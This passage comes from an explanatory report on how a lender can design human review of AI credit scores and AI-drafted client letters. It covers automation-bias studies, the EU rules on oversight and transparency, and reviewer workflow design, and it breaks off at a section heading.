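Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People were hardly better than chance with the hotel reviews, so on this view they had no sound basis for deciding when to disagree with the AI. They knew enough about birds to keep its good answers and reject many of the bad ones.

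In lending, both situations can arise in the same file. Predicting from income and payment history whether someone will repay is probably closer to the hotel reviews, since a good statistical model tends to weigh those figures better than a loan officer does. Noticing that the payslip and the credit file belong to different people is closer to the birds. A reviewer may therefore do a lot of good by checking the facts behind a score, but do harm by adjusting it on a hunch. In a case study of credit lending, HIIG argues that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. The knee scans partly support that, because clinicians did better without the AI in part of its uncertain range. But the facts in an ambiguous loan file don't settle the matter, and a loan officer may be guessing just as much as the model.

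An EU lender can't always act on the finding that AI alone is sometimes better, because Article 22 of the GDPR may require a person to decide. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where the law rules out full automation, it is useful to compare people using AI with people alone, and in that comparison AI usually improves people's decisions. The comparison with AI alone still matters because it shows whether review makes decisions about clients more accurate. Review has other possible benefits, since a reviewer can listen to a client and take responsibility for the outcome, but none of these experiments measured them.

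The results varied greatly across experiments, and the features that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only part of the variation. The experiments also predate today's AI systems. As systems improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, and if the pattern holds, human reviewers will make the result worse in more cases.

Reviewers may be more likely to accept a wrong risk score when a language model has written an explanation for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured text strengthens automation bias by conveying more confidence than the output deserves, but none of the studies it covers had tested this directly. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

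### Do experiments underrate professionals?

A bank might object that its loan officers would do better than people in a laboratory because they know their product, their decisions have consequences, and they can call the client. Some of the most alarming figures also come from artificial set-ups. In the mammogram study, 30% of the suggestions in the main round were wrong, and users would soon stop trusting a real product with that error rate.

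The hotline staff had information to check the scores against and noticed wrong ones, while the Joint Research Centre's participants had none. An experiment that withholds the case file almost certainly understates how well a good reviewer can catch errors with it.

Expertise is a weaker defence. The radiologists and the bankers in Italy and Germany were all professionals. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of the type of participant on how well people and AI did together. In the knee study, sports medicine experts were right 96.5% of the time alone and 98.2% with AI, which leaves little room for harm, but automation bias appeared at every level of expertise.

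Some features of real work make errors harder to catch than in an experiment. A radiologist who sees 12 wrong suggestions in 40 has many chances to become suspicious, but the lender's reviewer sees only about 3 wrong scores in 100. In other monitoring tasks, such as screening luggage, people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Study participants also know they are being watched and have no backlog. Accountability may make a reviewer more careful, but it can also discourage disagreement, since few people get into trouble for agreeing with the computer and the Polish clerks expected trouble for disagreeing with it.

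A bank therefore can't assume that its own staff do better or worse than the published figures. The hotline and the job centres were both real workplaces with experienced staff, but hotline staff noticed wrong scores, while job centre staff hardly ever changed a result.

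## Checking client letters and messages drafted by AI

Most of a client letter is easier to check than a credit score, because anyone with access to the lender's records can look up facts such as the loan amount requested and the deadline for complaints. Even so, experienced doctors missed most of the errors that researchers planted in AI-drafted messages. A letter can also explain a refusal with a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

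The AI Act's rules on human oversight do not usually cover these checks, because a tool that only puts a finished decision into words is generally not high-risk. The lender's letters instead come under the Act's transparency duties in Article 50 and under financial, consumer and data protection law.

### When clients have to know that AI is involved

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. At the lender, this mainly applies to its website chatbot and any software agent that answers emails by itself. A lender that built its own chatbot is the provider.

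The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 exempt AI-drafted replies from this notice requirement if they have been "properly reviewed and sent by humans" who are the client's main contacts. It is not enough that an employee could step in. If staff check one email in twenty and the rest go straight to clients, the unchecked emails need the notice.

The notice must be easy for the client to see. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One clear notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders where AI is more likely to mislead people, such as financial advice, insurance and complaints handling.

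Article 50(2) requires the provider of a drafting tool to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Spelling corrections, translations and other edits that do not change the meaning are exempt, but review by an employee does not exempt a text. The client usually cannot see the mark, which shows that AI produced the text but not whether the text is correct.

The exemption for human-reviewed text in Article 50 concerns a different duty. Under Article 50(4), deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial firm that publishes AI-written market commentary without substantive human review. A refusal letter to one applicant needs no label under Article 50(4), even if nobody has reviewed it,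 because it is not published and the Commission expressly excludes professional correspondence.

The Commission's definition of human review is still a useful standard for checking letters. It requires someone who knows the subject to examine the substance deliberately and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spell-check or a quick approval does not count. The exemption no longer applies if AI changes the substance after sign-off, so a lender that adopts this standard should not let a tool rewrite letters that a reviewer has already approved.

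Some organisations tell recipients about their use of AI anyway. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a draft message to a patient that ends by saying a named employee had "reviewed and edited" it. The statement was already in the draft, so an employee who sent the draft without reading it would have told the patient something false.

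### The firm answers for what it sends

Article 24(3) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires all information that an investment firm addresses to clients to be "fair, clear and not misleading". Article 17(2) of the Insurance Distribution Directive sets the same standard for firms that sell insurance. Both provisions cover individual emails as well as advertisements, and neither makes an exception for text written by software.

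A message can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose the lender also arranges credit life insurance and tells a client, in an email drafted by AI, that the policy pays off her loan if she dies. If the policy excludes an illness she already has and the email omits this, she may buy cover that is of little use to her.

The new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, requires a lender that refuses a loan to inform the applicant of the refusal and, if it assessed her automatically, of her right to a human assessment. The directive uses the words "fair, clear and not misleading" for advertising and marketing, which a refusal probably isn't. A refusal is also not an investment service or an insurance sale, so the rules for those don't apply. The GDPR requires the personal data in the refusal letter to be accurate. The EU's general ban on misleading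 commercial practices may also apply, for instance if a false statement about the applicant's rights stops her from contesting the decision.

A lender can't pass this responsibility to its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling does not bind European courts, but they would probably reject the argument too. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, likewise holds investment firms responsible when they use AI.

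### What doctors missed

The most relevant experiment on checking drafts comes from American medicine. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelt medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

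In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, each doctor missed 66.6% of the wrong drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the wrong drafts without any edits. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

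The two sets of figures also show that a reviewer can edit a draft and still miss an error in it. If at least 65% of the doctors missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft unchanged, at least 20% changed something and left the error in. A lender that treats edits as proof of careful review would count reviewers like these as careful.

All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have made the same mistakes without one. A doctor who had not kept up with vaccination guidance might have given outdated advice anyway. The study is also small, with only four errors.

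Other research suggests that a draft does influence the reply. *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, an earlier study at Mass General Brigham, found that without editing, 58% of GPT-4's drafts were acceptable and 7% would have been unsafe. Doctors' edited replies were closer in length and content to the drafts than to replies doctors wrote without one. That can benefit patients, since the drafts contained more educational information. But a doctor who starts from a draft may also adopt its assessment of the patient's problem.

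Good style may make errors in AI drafts harder to spot. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which includes drafting a judgment. None of the models produced a sound judgment, and some cited laws that do not exist. Even so, the texts looked legally valid to the expert jury at first glance.

### How far the medical results apply to a bank

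Some errors in bank letters should be easier to find than a diabetic emergency, which takes medical judgement to recognise. A loan officer can compare an interest rate with the contract, for example. But a misspelt medicine is also easy to check, and at least 13 doctors missed it. Errors were also common in the simulation (4 in 18), and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare.

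Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors may be easier to catch because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model's errors tend to read smoothly. The paper also says that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

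*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains that omissions in legal documents are harder to find than made-up citations, because a lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the case exists but must redo the research to discover that a draft omits an important case. Williams also finds that studies of legal AI measure how often the tools fail but not how likely people are to catch the failures. None of the studies described here tested loan officers or insurance staff on client letters, so the medical results suggest a risk for banks but don't provide an estimate of their error rate.

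Routine letters are easier to check than legal research in one respect, because the lender knows in advance what they must contain. A reviewer with a list of required items can notice a missing complaints address without redoing the whole case.

### A refusal letter, claim by claim

Suppose a language model drafts this letter:

> Dear Ms Novak, thank you for applying on 3 November for a loan of €12,000 over 60 months. Unfortunately, we cannot offer you this loan, because your income is too low and you have missed a credit card payment. You may ask for an employee to reassess your application within 30 days.

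The lender's scoring system puts her risk of default at 21%, compared with 8% for the average applicant. A widely used method called SHAP divides this 13-percentage-point difference among the facts about her. The 60-month term adds 9 points, the amount adds 5 and a recent change of address adds 3. Her income counts in her favour, taking off 4 points. She missed a card payment three years ago, but the scoring system considers only the past two years.

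| Claim | What to check it against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name, date, amount and term | The loan application | Correct |
| Her income is too low | The reviewer's recorded reason and the breakdown of the score | Wrong: her income lowered the estimated risk |
| She missed a card payment | The credit file for the fact, the breakdown for its effect | True, but it did not affect the score |
| She has 30 days to request a reassessment | The current legal text for this product and country | Out of date: it is now 60 days |
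| Nothing about the loan term | The breakdown of the score | The main reason is missing |
| Nothing about complaints | The list of required contents | Missing |

The error about the missed payment is the easiest to overlook. A conscientious reviewer finds the missed payment in the credit file and marks the claim as correct. She would also have to check whether it played any part in the refusal. The mistake matters to Ms Novak, who may now wait for a pay rise when a smaller or shorter loan might have been approved.

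This example assumes that the reviewer relied on the score. If she refused the loan because a payslip showed that Ms Novak's job ends in March, that is the true reason, and a drafting tool that sees only the score will get it wrong. The reviewer should therefore record her reason before the tool writes anything. (The client's legal right to reasons is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

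### How often models give the wrong reason

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, asked five language models to explain refusals to 100 applicants from a German credit dataset. The models received the three facts that had most affected each prediction and the direction of each effect. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, described the direction correctly in 98% of cases, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, in 60.5%. Across this and three other datasets, 86% of the direction errors presented a favourable fact as a reason for the adverse decision, as in Ms Novak's letter.

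The German data, from the 1970s, are a hard test. For example, having no current account counted in an applicant's favour, which few people would guess. Newer models will probably do better. But if the lender sends 3,000 refusals a month with three reasons in each, even a 2% error rate means about 180 wrong reasons a month.

GPT-4o mini was also less accurate for women, identifying the main reason correctly for 90% of men but only 65% of women. This was because it tended to present the state of an applicant's current account as the main reason, whether or not it was, and the account was the main reason more often for men. A more accurate model would prevent such errors, but hiding the applicant's sex from a drafting tool would not, because the errors result from other facts in the file.

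Careful instructions do not ensure that an explanation drafted by AI is correct. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes an applicant who asked to borrow $92,000, a full year's income, for a business venture. The amount was by far the main reason for the high risk estimate. The language model had been told to explain the factors supplied to it, but it attributed the risk partly to the applicant's age, income and plans, all of which had lowered the estimate, and never mentioned the amount. This was a single case with a small, old model, so it does not show how often such errors happen.

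Models explain decisions better when they are given the reasons than when they have to find them. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), three models reliably reproduced the ranking of factors they received, but their own explanations of credit risk often did not match those from established methods.

The main reason is sometimes debatable. A breakdown of a score compares the applicant with other people, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that the main reason can change with the comparison group even though the applicant and the model stay the same. Ms Novak's loan term might stand out most when she is compared with all applicants, but the loan amount might stand out most when she is compared with those who only just passed. The lender should choose one method and keep to it, because otherwise the tool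 could pick whichever reason sounds best.

For decades, US rules have required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Lenders can select those reasons by several methods, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". Neither reason in Ms Novak's letter would meet that requirement.

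### Four ways to check messages

The lender can have an employee read every letter in full, lock the standard passages in a template, have software compare each letter with its sources, or check only a sample. The table shows how each method would deal with the errors in Ms Novak's letter.

| Method | Wrong reasons | Old deadline | Missing complaints information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Found if the reviewer opens the breakdown of the score | Found if she knows the new deadline | Found if she uses a list |
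| Template with locked passages | Prevented if the reasons come from the decision record | Prevented if the template is current | Prevented |
| Automatic source checks | Found | Found if the software has the current legal text | Found if the software has a list |
| Sampling | Probably sent | Probably sent | Probably sent |

Full review is the most flexible method and the most expensive. It suits a reply to a client who has described a divorce and two missed payments, because no template fits her situation. It may not save any time, though. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes its researchers' analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and reports that editing a draft may take a doctor longer than writing the reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted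 replies and reports inconsistent time savings, perhaps partly because nearly all drafts needed editing.

Templates suit refusal letters well. The lender's lawyers write the passages on rights and deadlines once, the system inserts the amount and date from the application, and the reasons come from an approved list linked to the decision record. The language model might then write only a sentence or two, and the lender may not need a model for these letters at all. But a mistake in a locked passage reaches every client. If the deadline changes and nobody updates the template, 3,000 letters a month will be wrong, and reviewers may miss the error because they have stopped reading that paragraph.

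A language model can also help a user with a template instead of writing the text for them. *In With the Old* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model compares a user's text with the requirements for a document, identifies what is missing and asks the user for it. This addresses omissions, which people find hardest to see.

Automatic checks against the source data are most useful for the reasons given for a decision. Pratama and Tseng propose three checks: every factor in the text must be among those supplied, its direction must match the source, and the most important factor must appear. In Ms Novak's case, the first check would flag the missed payment, the second the income, and the third the missing loan term. If a letter fails, the system uses a fixed template instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes similar software that also checks the figures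 and the order of the reasons, then returns corrections to the drafting model.

The software that reads the letter can make mistakes too. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a language model to extract the claims from each explanation, and a manual check of 100 results found 94 entirely correct. Open-ended checking is harder. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), GPT-5 found 84.4% of the false citations planted in excerpts from legal briefs, but the study's combined accuracy measure implies that roughly six in ten of the model's warnings were false alarms. A reviewer who gets that many false alarms will soon start to dismiss the warnings.

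Software also has trouble spotting omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. A bank letter is simpler than a research paper, and a list of required contents makes omissions much easier to detect.

Checking a letter against its source does not show whether the source is right. If Ms Novak's credit file contains another person's debts, the software will confirm that the letter matches the score, and the letter will accurately explain a wrong decision. Someone still has to review the decision before the tool drafts the letter.

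Checking only a sample is suitable for messages that would do little harm if wrong, such as confirmations that a document has arrived. A sample lets the lender estimate how often the tool makes mistakes, but it does not protect the clients whose messages are not checked. If 1 in 100 messages is wrong and an employee reads 100 of the 5,000 sent in a month, she has about a 37% chance of seeing no errors, even though about 50 clients receive a wrong message.

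The lender should choose which messages to sample based on their content, not their length. A two-line email telling a client that she can't skip two payments conveys a decision about her, so an employee should make that decision before any tool drafts the email.

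## Designing a review that can change the outcome

Hotline staff in Allegheny County noticed wrong scores, while Polish job centre clerks rarely changed a result. The way their employers set up the work probably helps explain the difference. A lender faces similar choices about how to set up reviews, starting with which cases a person will see.

### Every case, some cases or the whole system

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by what happens if the person does nothing. She is "in the loop" if no decision can go out without her, and "on the loop" if the system decides by default but she can stop or change the result. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. If a lender holds every refusal until an employee approves it, she is in the loop. If it sends refusals after an hour unless somebody objects, she is on the loop,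 even if her screen looks almost the same.

A compulsory signature also prevents a decision from taking effect until someone signs, however little thought they give it. Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR requires a person in the decision process, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone with the preparation and the means to intervene. They think the second requirement may protect clients better. An employee who approves 500 files a day without reading them changes nothing, but a colleague who monitors the totals can stop a system that has gone wrong.

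This compares good supervision of the system with poor review of individual decisions, but even good supervision has a weakness. Someone who goes through last week's decisions can improve next week's, but that comes too late for the refusal Ms Novak has already received. To change her result, a person must be able to act before it takes effect, for instance because the lender holds each day's refusals overnight. The lender therefore needs both supervision of the system and review of individual refusals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three layers: people who correct single outputs, people who watch for patterns across outputs and can have the system retrained, and compliance staff who enforce the rules.

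In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check borderline marks or areas where they knew the AI was weak. Some also concentrated on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is a good reason not to let reviewers choose their own files.

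A lender that can't give every file proper attention has to select. One obvious method is to send people the cases in which the model is least sure. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine this method for consumer credit under UK law. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model puts the probability of repayment at *p*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

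Entropy is highest, at 1, when *p* is 50%, and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. A lender with a threshold of 0.9 would select every applicant whose *p* lies between about 32% and 68%.

The lender could then withhold the score, so that the loan officer decides alone, or show it with a yellow flag. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the flag on legal grounds. Model predictions tend to be less certain for groups with short or patchy credit records. Withholding the score would send more applicants from these groups into a slower process that depends on the individual loan officer, and this may be indirect discrimination. But flags may not improve decisions, since a loan officer may treat one as a reason to refuse someone the model would have passed. Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova and colleagues on bail judges, not lenders, in which most overrides were no better than random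 or favoured people who already had an advantage.

Uncertainty is also a poor guide to the errors that reviewers are best at finding. The nurse with someone else's debts in her credit file gets a low score with high confidence, so her file would never reach a reviewer. The lender would do better to select files by consequence, starting with every proposed refusal, and to add files in which the documents contradict the data behind the score. It should also review some of the files it didn't select. If it finds errors there as often as in the selected files, the selection rule isn't working.

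### Who reviews

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. It sets out four conditions, all of which a reviewer must meet to be effective.

| Condition | What it means | How a loan reviewer might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | She can make a real difference to the outcome | She overrides the score, but the contract software still blocks the loan |
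| Access to knowledge | She knows enough about the case, the risk and what she can do about it | She can't open the payslips, or doesn't know that the score ignores income from abroad |
| Self-control | She can choose a course of action and carry it through | She is on her 200th file of the day and has stopped reading |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to do what the role requires | Her bonus depends on how many files she closes |

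Each of these can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is enough. They also regard the first three as the conditions for moral responsibility. A lender can therefore test whether a reviewer is effective by asking if it would be fair to blame her for a wrong refusal. If it would be unfair because she couldn't have known or couldn't have acted, she isn't an effective reviewer.

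The legal tests deal mostly with authority and competence, so a lender could easily overlook the reviewer's intentions, which can go wrong without anyone being dishonest. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also guard against unfair hiring. Similarly, a loan officer whose pay depends on lending volume has a reason to overrule low scores, and one whose record shows only the loans that defaulted has a reason to accept them.

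Power and knowledge also seem to affect each other. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw less of a connection between themselves and the crash. A reviewer who learns that her overrides are always reversed may stop trying to understand the files.

Expertise helps reviewers catch AI errors, but only to a limited extent. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the lay participants 75.5%.

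Reviewers' attitudes to AI may matter as well. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had expressed more scepticism about AI in an earlier survey missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Their suspicion helped overall because four of the seven figures that counted in the results were wrong. Only 3 in 100 of the lender's scores are wrong, so recruiting sceptics could easily do more harm than good there.

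A manager can easily check the reviewers by asking them what the score leaves out. If they can't name anything, they have no basis for correcting the score, and the lender has either chosen the wrong reviewers or told them too little.

### What the reviewer sees, and when

The aim is for reviewers to rely on the score appropriately, not simply to trust it less. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a literature review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses "appropriate reliance" to mean that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

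Most screens show the machine's answer first and ask the user to confirm or change it. The answer then becomes an anchor, and people adjust too little from it. Researchers have tried to prevent this with "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can see or accept the advice. In an early test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), participants had to find and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Cognitive forcing reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. However, there was a trade-off between how well people performed and how much they liked the system, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

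In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that people judged a case more accurately before seeing a misleading AI rating than after. They gave 150 people from Spain three criminal cases, with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the witnesses. About half the participants judged each case before they saw the rating, and the rest judged it afterwards. In that last case, 66% of those who judged first were right, against 37% of those who saw the rating first.

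Those who had judged first then saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change it. Only 43% gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group at the same step. The wrong advice mostly made people hedge rather than adopt the AI's view. Of the 150 participants, 58 were right, 25 followed the AI, and the other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. In a second experiment, with 260 participants and nine cases, those who judged first again did better, but the advantage again disappeared once they saw the rating.

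A loan officer has to say yes or no, so she can't hedge in the same way. Still, the experiments suggest that the lender should ask for a reviewer's first judgement, record it, and react when the reviewer abandons it.

Newer evidence on cognitive forcing is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person study in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias from AI advice when people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. This is worrying for lenders, because predicting default is more like predicting violence than like finding carbohydrates. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people assign to language models, mentions findings that forcing can make automation bias worse.

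Another reason to ask first is that people stop admitting doubt when AI advice is available. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time in one experiment and 44% in another. When they could consult an AI, they hardly ever declined, although they were just as free to do so. If the lender wants reviewers to use an "unsure" button, it should offer it before showing the score.

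Explanations are a less dependable remedy than they seem. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), interfaces that explained the AI's advice increased people's understanding and trust, which partly explained why they relied on it too much. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added analysis written by a language model and found no significant change in accuracy or reliance. But the parole experiment *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found a benefit from explanations specifically about fairness.

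Five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* also summarises, may explain some of the disagreement. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. An explanation such as "Debts lowered this score" gives a reviewer almost nothing to check. If the screen shows that the score includes an open debt of €8,000 to a named bank, the reviewer can compare that with the bank's letter in half a minute.

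*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives some support to this piece-by-piece approach. A default judgment is a ruling for a creditor because the debtor didn't respond. The AI made a recommendation on each of seven requirements, such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. People were more accurate on all seven with its help, improving from 78% to 87% on the payment date. They still had a slight tendency to accept its wrong recommendations.

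In *Engaging with AI* (2025), confidence figures significantly improved the match between people's reliance on the AI and its correctness, while text and visual explanations did not. A credit score, though, is often already a probability, and a second percentage next to it would confuse people. The lender could instead show how much data the score is based on, such as four months of payment history. It should also test any confidence figure separately for different groups of clients, because such figures can be accurate on average but wrong for a minority.

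If reviewers nearly always drop a first judgement that differs from the score, the lender is paying for independent judgements and not using them.

### Time, workload and the price of disagreeing

Each of these steps takes time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the methods that reduced over-reliance most were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome. A lender that asks reviewers for a first judgement but keeps the limit of three minutes a file will probably get hasty guesses. Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly. For example, a reviewer who stops to phone a client looks slow under a target of 20 files an hour.

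Reviewers can also get bored. When a system is right for weeks on end, it is rational for them to turn their attention to something else, and this becomes a habit because nothing bad happens when they do. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. Reviewers who spend part of the week on ordinary lending work may be less prone to it, and would keep up the skills they need to spot a bad score.

A common rule requires a written reason only when the reviewer departs from the score, since an override is unusual and may be questioned later. This makes it harder to disagree, which takes several minutes and some courage, than to agree with one click. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who knows she must report a change may leave the output alone if she doubts she can explain the change well.

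RisCanvi, which estimates whether prison inmates in Catalonia will reoffend, has a similar imbalance, because an official who changes its estimate needs a second person to validate the change. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with RisCanvi 3.2% of the time, even though only about two in ten of the inmates it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. The validation rule may not be the main reason officials disagree so rarely, since the system doesn't show them how often its high-risk ratings turn out to be correct.

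Beck and colleagues tested the effect of extra work directly. Half of their participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The first group made fewer corrections and missed more errors. But they rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68% against 66%, a difference that disappeared in the fuller analysis).

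Some effort before an override is useful, especially at a lender where 97 of 100 scores are sound and a reviewer may be acting on a hunch. But the common rule requires that effort only when the reviewer overrides the score. The lender could instead require a short reason for every decision, naming the document or fact that settled it. Reviewers will be tempted to paste in "consistent with file", so the software should make them select the document.

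Paying reviewers for accuracy is unlikely to solve the problem. Beck and colleagues offered a 75 pence bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small, but difficulty may have mattered more than motivation. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of the errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules, which a bigger bonus wouldn't have taught them.

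The lender should compare how often reviewers override decisions on quiet and busy days. If they do so half as often on busy days, the workload is affecting the outcome of some cases.

### A second reviewer

As in the Uber case, the value of any countersignature depends on what the second person contributes. A colleague who sees the score, the same summary and the first reviewer's conclusion is subject to the same influences as the first reviewer. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who have seen the same AI suggestion can make their work look better than it is.

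A second reader helps only if the two readers miss different errors. If each catches half of the wrong scores and they miss errors independently, together they catch three quarters. If they miss the same ones, the lender pays for two readers and catches no more than one would. It may catch fewer, because each reader may leave the hard work to the other. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk of relying on the other reader when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

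An independent second reader reads the file and records her own view before she sees the score or her colleague's conclusion. This is too expensive to do for every case, so it makes sense to concentrate on those where the first reader and the AI disagree. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should judge first, the AI should then offer a second opinion, and someone else should make the final decision when the two differ.

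If only disagreements go to a second reader, disagreeing with the score brings delay and scrutiny that agreeing avoids. Hotline staff in Allegheny County departed from wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, so the extra step does not necessarily deter disagreement. The lender can still reduce the imbalance by also sending the second reader a random selection of agreements. The second reader should not be the first reviewer's line manager. If she goes for months without changing a result, or finishes each file in seconds, she is only countersigning the first reviewer's decisions.

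### A design for the loan score

Suppose the lender's system proposes to refuse 3,000 of its 10,000 monthly applicants. A reviewer examines all 3,000 files and 1,000 proposed approvals that the software picks at random. The approvals let her find errors of omission, such as the forged payslip. They also make it harder for her to guess the score, which a queue of only proposed refusals would reveal.

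The reviewer opens each file without seeing the score. The screen shows the client's documents next to the facts that the scoring system used. She checks whether they match and notes anything important that is missing from the system's data. She records "approve", "refuse" or "unsure" before the screen shows the score, the facts that affected it most and the length of the credit history behind it. She then makes her decision and selects the document or fact that settled it, whether or not she agrees with the score.

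If the first reviewer is unsure, changes her mind or disagrees with the score, the file goes to a second reviewer, who reads it in the same way and then decides. Each month, 200 files on which the first reviewer and the score agreed also go to a second reviewer. Another employee, who doesn't report to the head of sales, supervises the whole system. He tracks refusals by region and client group, looks at how reviewers work on busy days, and can stop the scoring.

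| Task | Assumption | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 4,000 files at 12 minutes | 800 |
| Second review | 400 doubtful or disputed files and 200 others, at 12 minutes | 120 |
| Supervising the system | One full-time employee | 145 |
| Training and feedback | About 4 hours for each of 7 reviewers | 30 |
| Total | | 1,095 |

This comes to between seven and eight full-time people, about twice as many as the three-minute check of every file would need. If an hour of staff time costs €40, the lender pays about €4.40 per application. The estimate depends on how often reviewers disagree with the score. If they disagree in 800 files instead of 400, the second review takes another 80 hours. Some clients will also wait a day or two longer for an answer.

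None of the experiments above tested this combination. The case for comparing facts with documents is stronger than the case for hiding the score until the reviewer has made a first judgement, because the benefit of judging first can disappear quickly. A lender that has to save money should therefore cut the first judgement before it cuts the time for reading the file.

The design leaves 6,000 approvals a month without human review. The lender would need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for those, and might not qualify. Reviewing them would take 1,200 more hours a month, or about eight more people. Without that review, some clients will get loans they can't repay because of errors nobody checked for.

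Some refused applicants remain unprotected too. If the credit file contains another person's debt and none of the documents contradicts it, the reviewer has no reason to doubt the score. She is also unlikely to notice if the model underrates people with short credit histories, and the supervisor can't tell how many of those refused would have repaid.

Reviewers also can't repair a policy that is unfair to begin with. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that even overseers who correct every inaccurate output can't prevent the harm from a system that is unjust when it works as intended. Good oversight may even make such a system harder to criticise. If the lender sets its cut-off so high that hardly anyone on a temporary contract can pass, those applicants will still go without a loan even when reviewers check every fact correctly.

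## Measuring whether the review works

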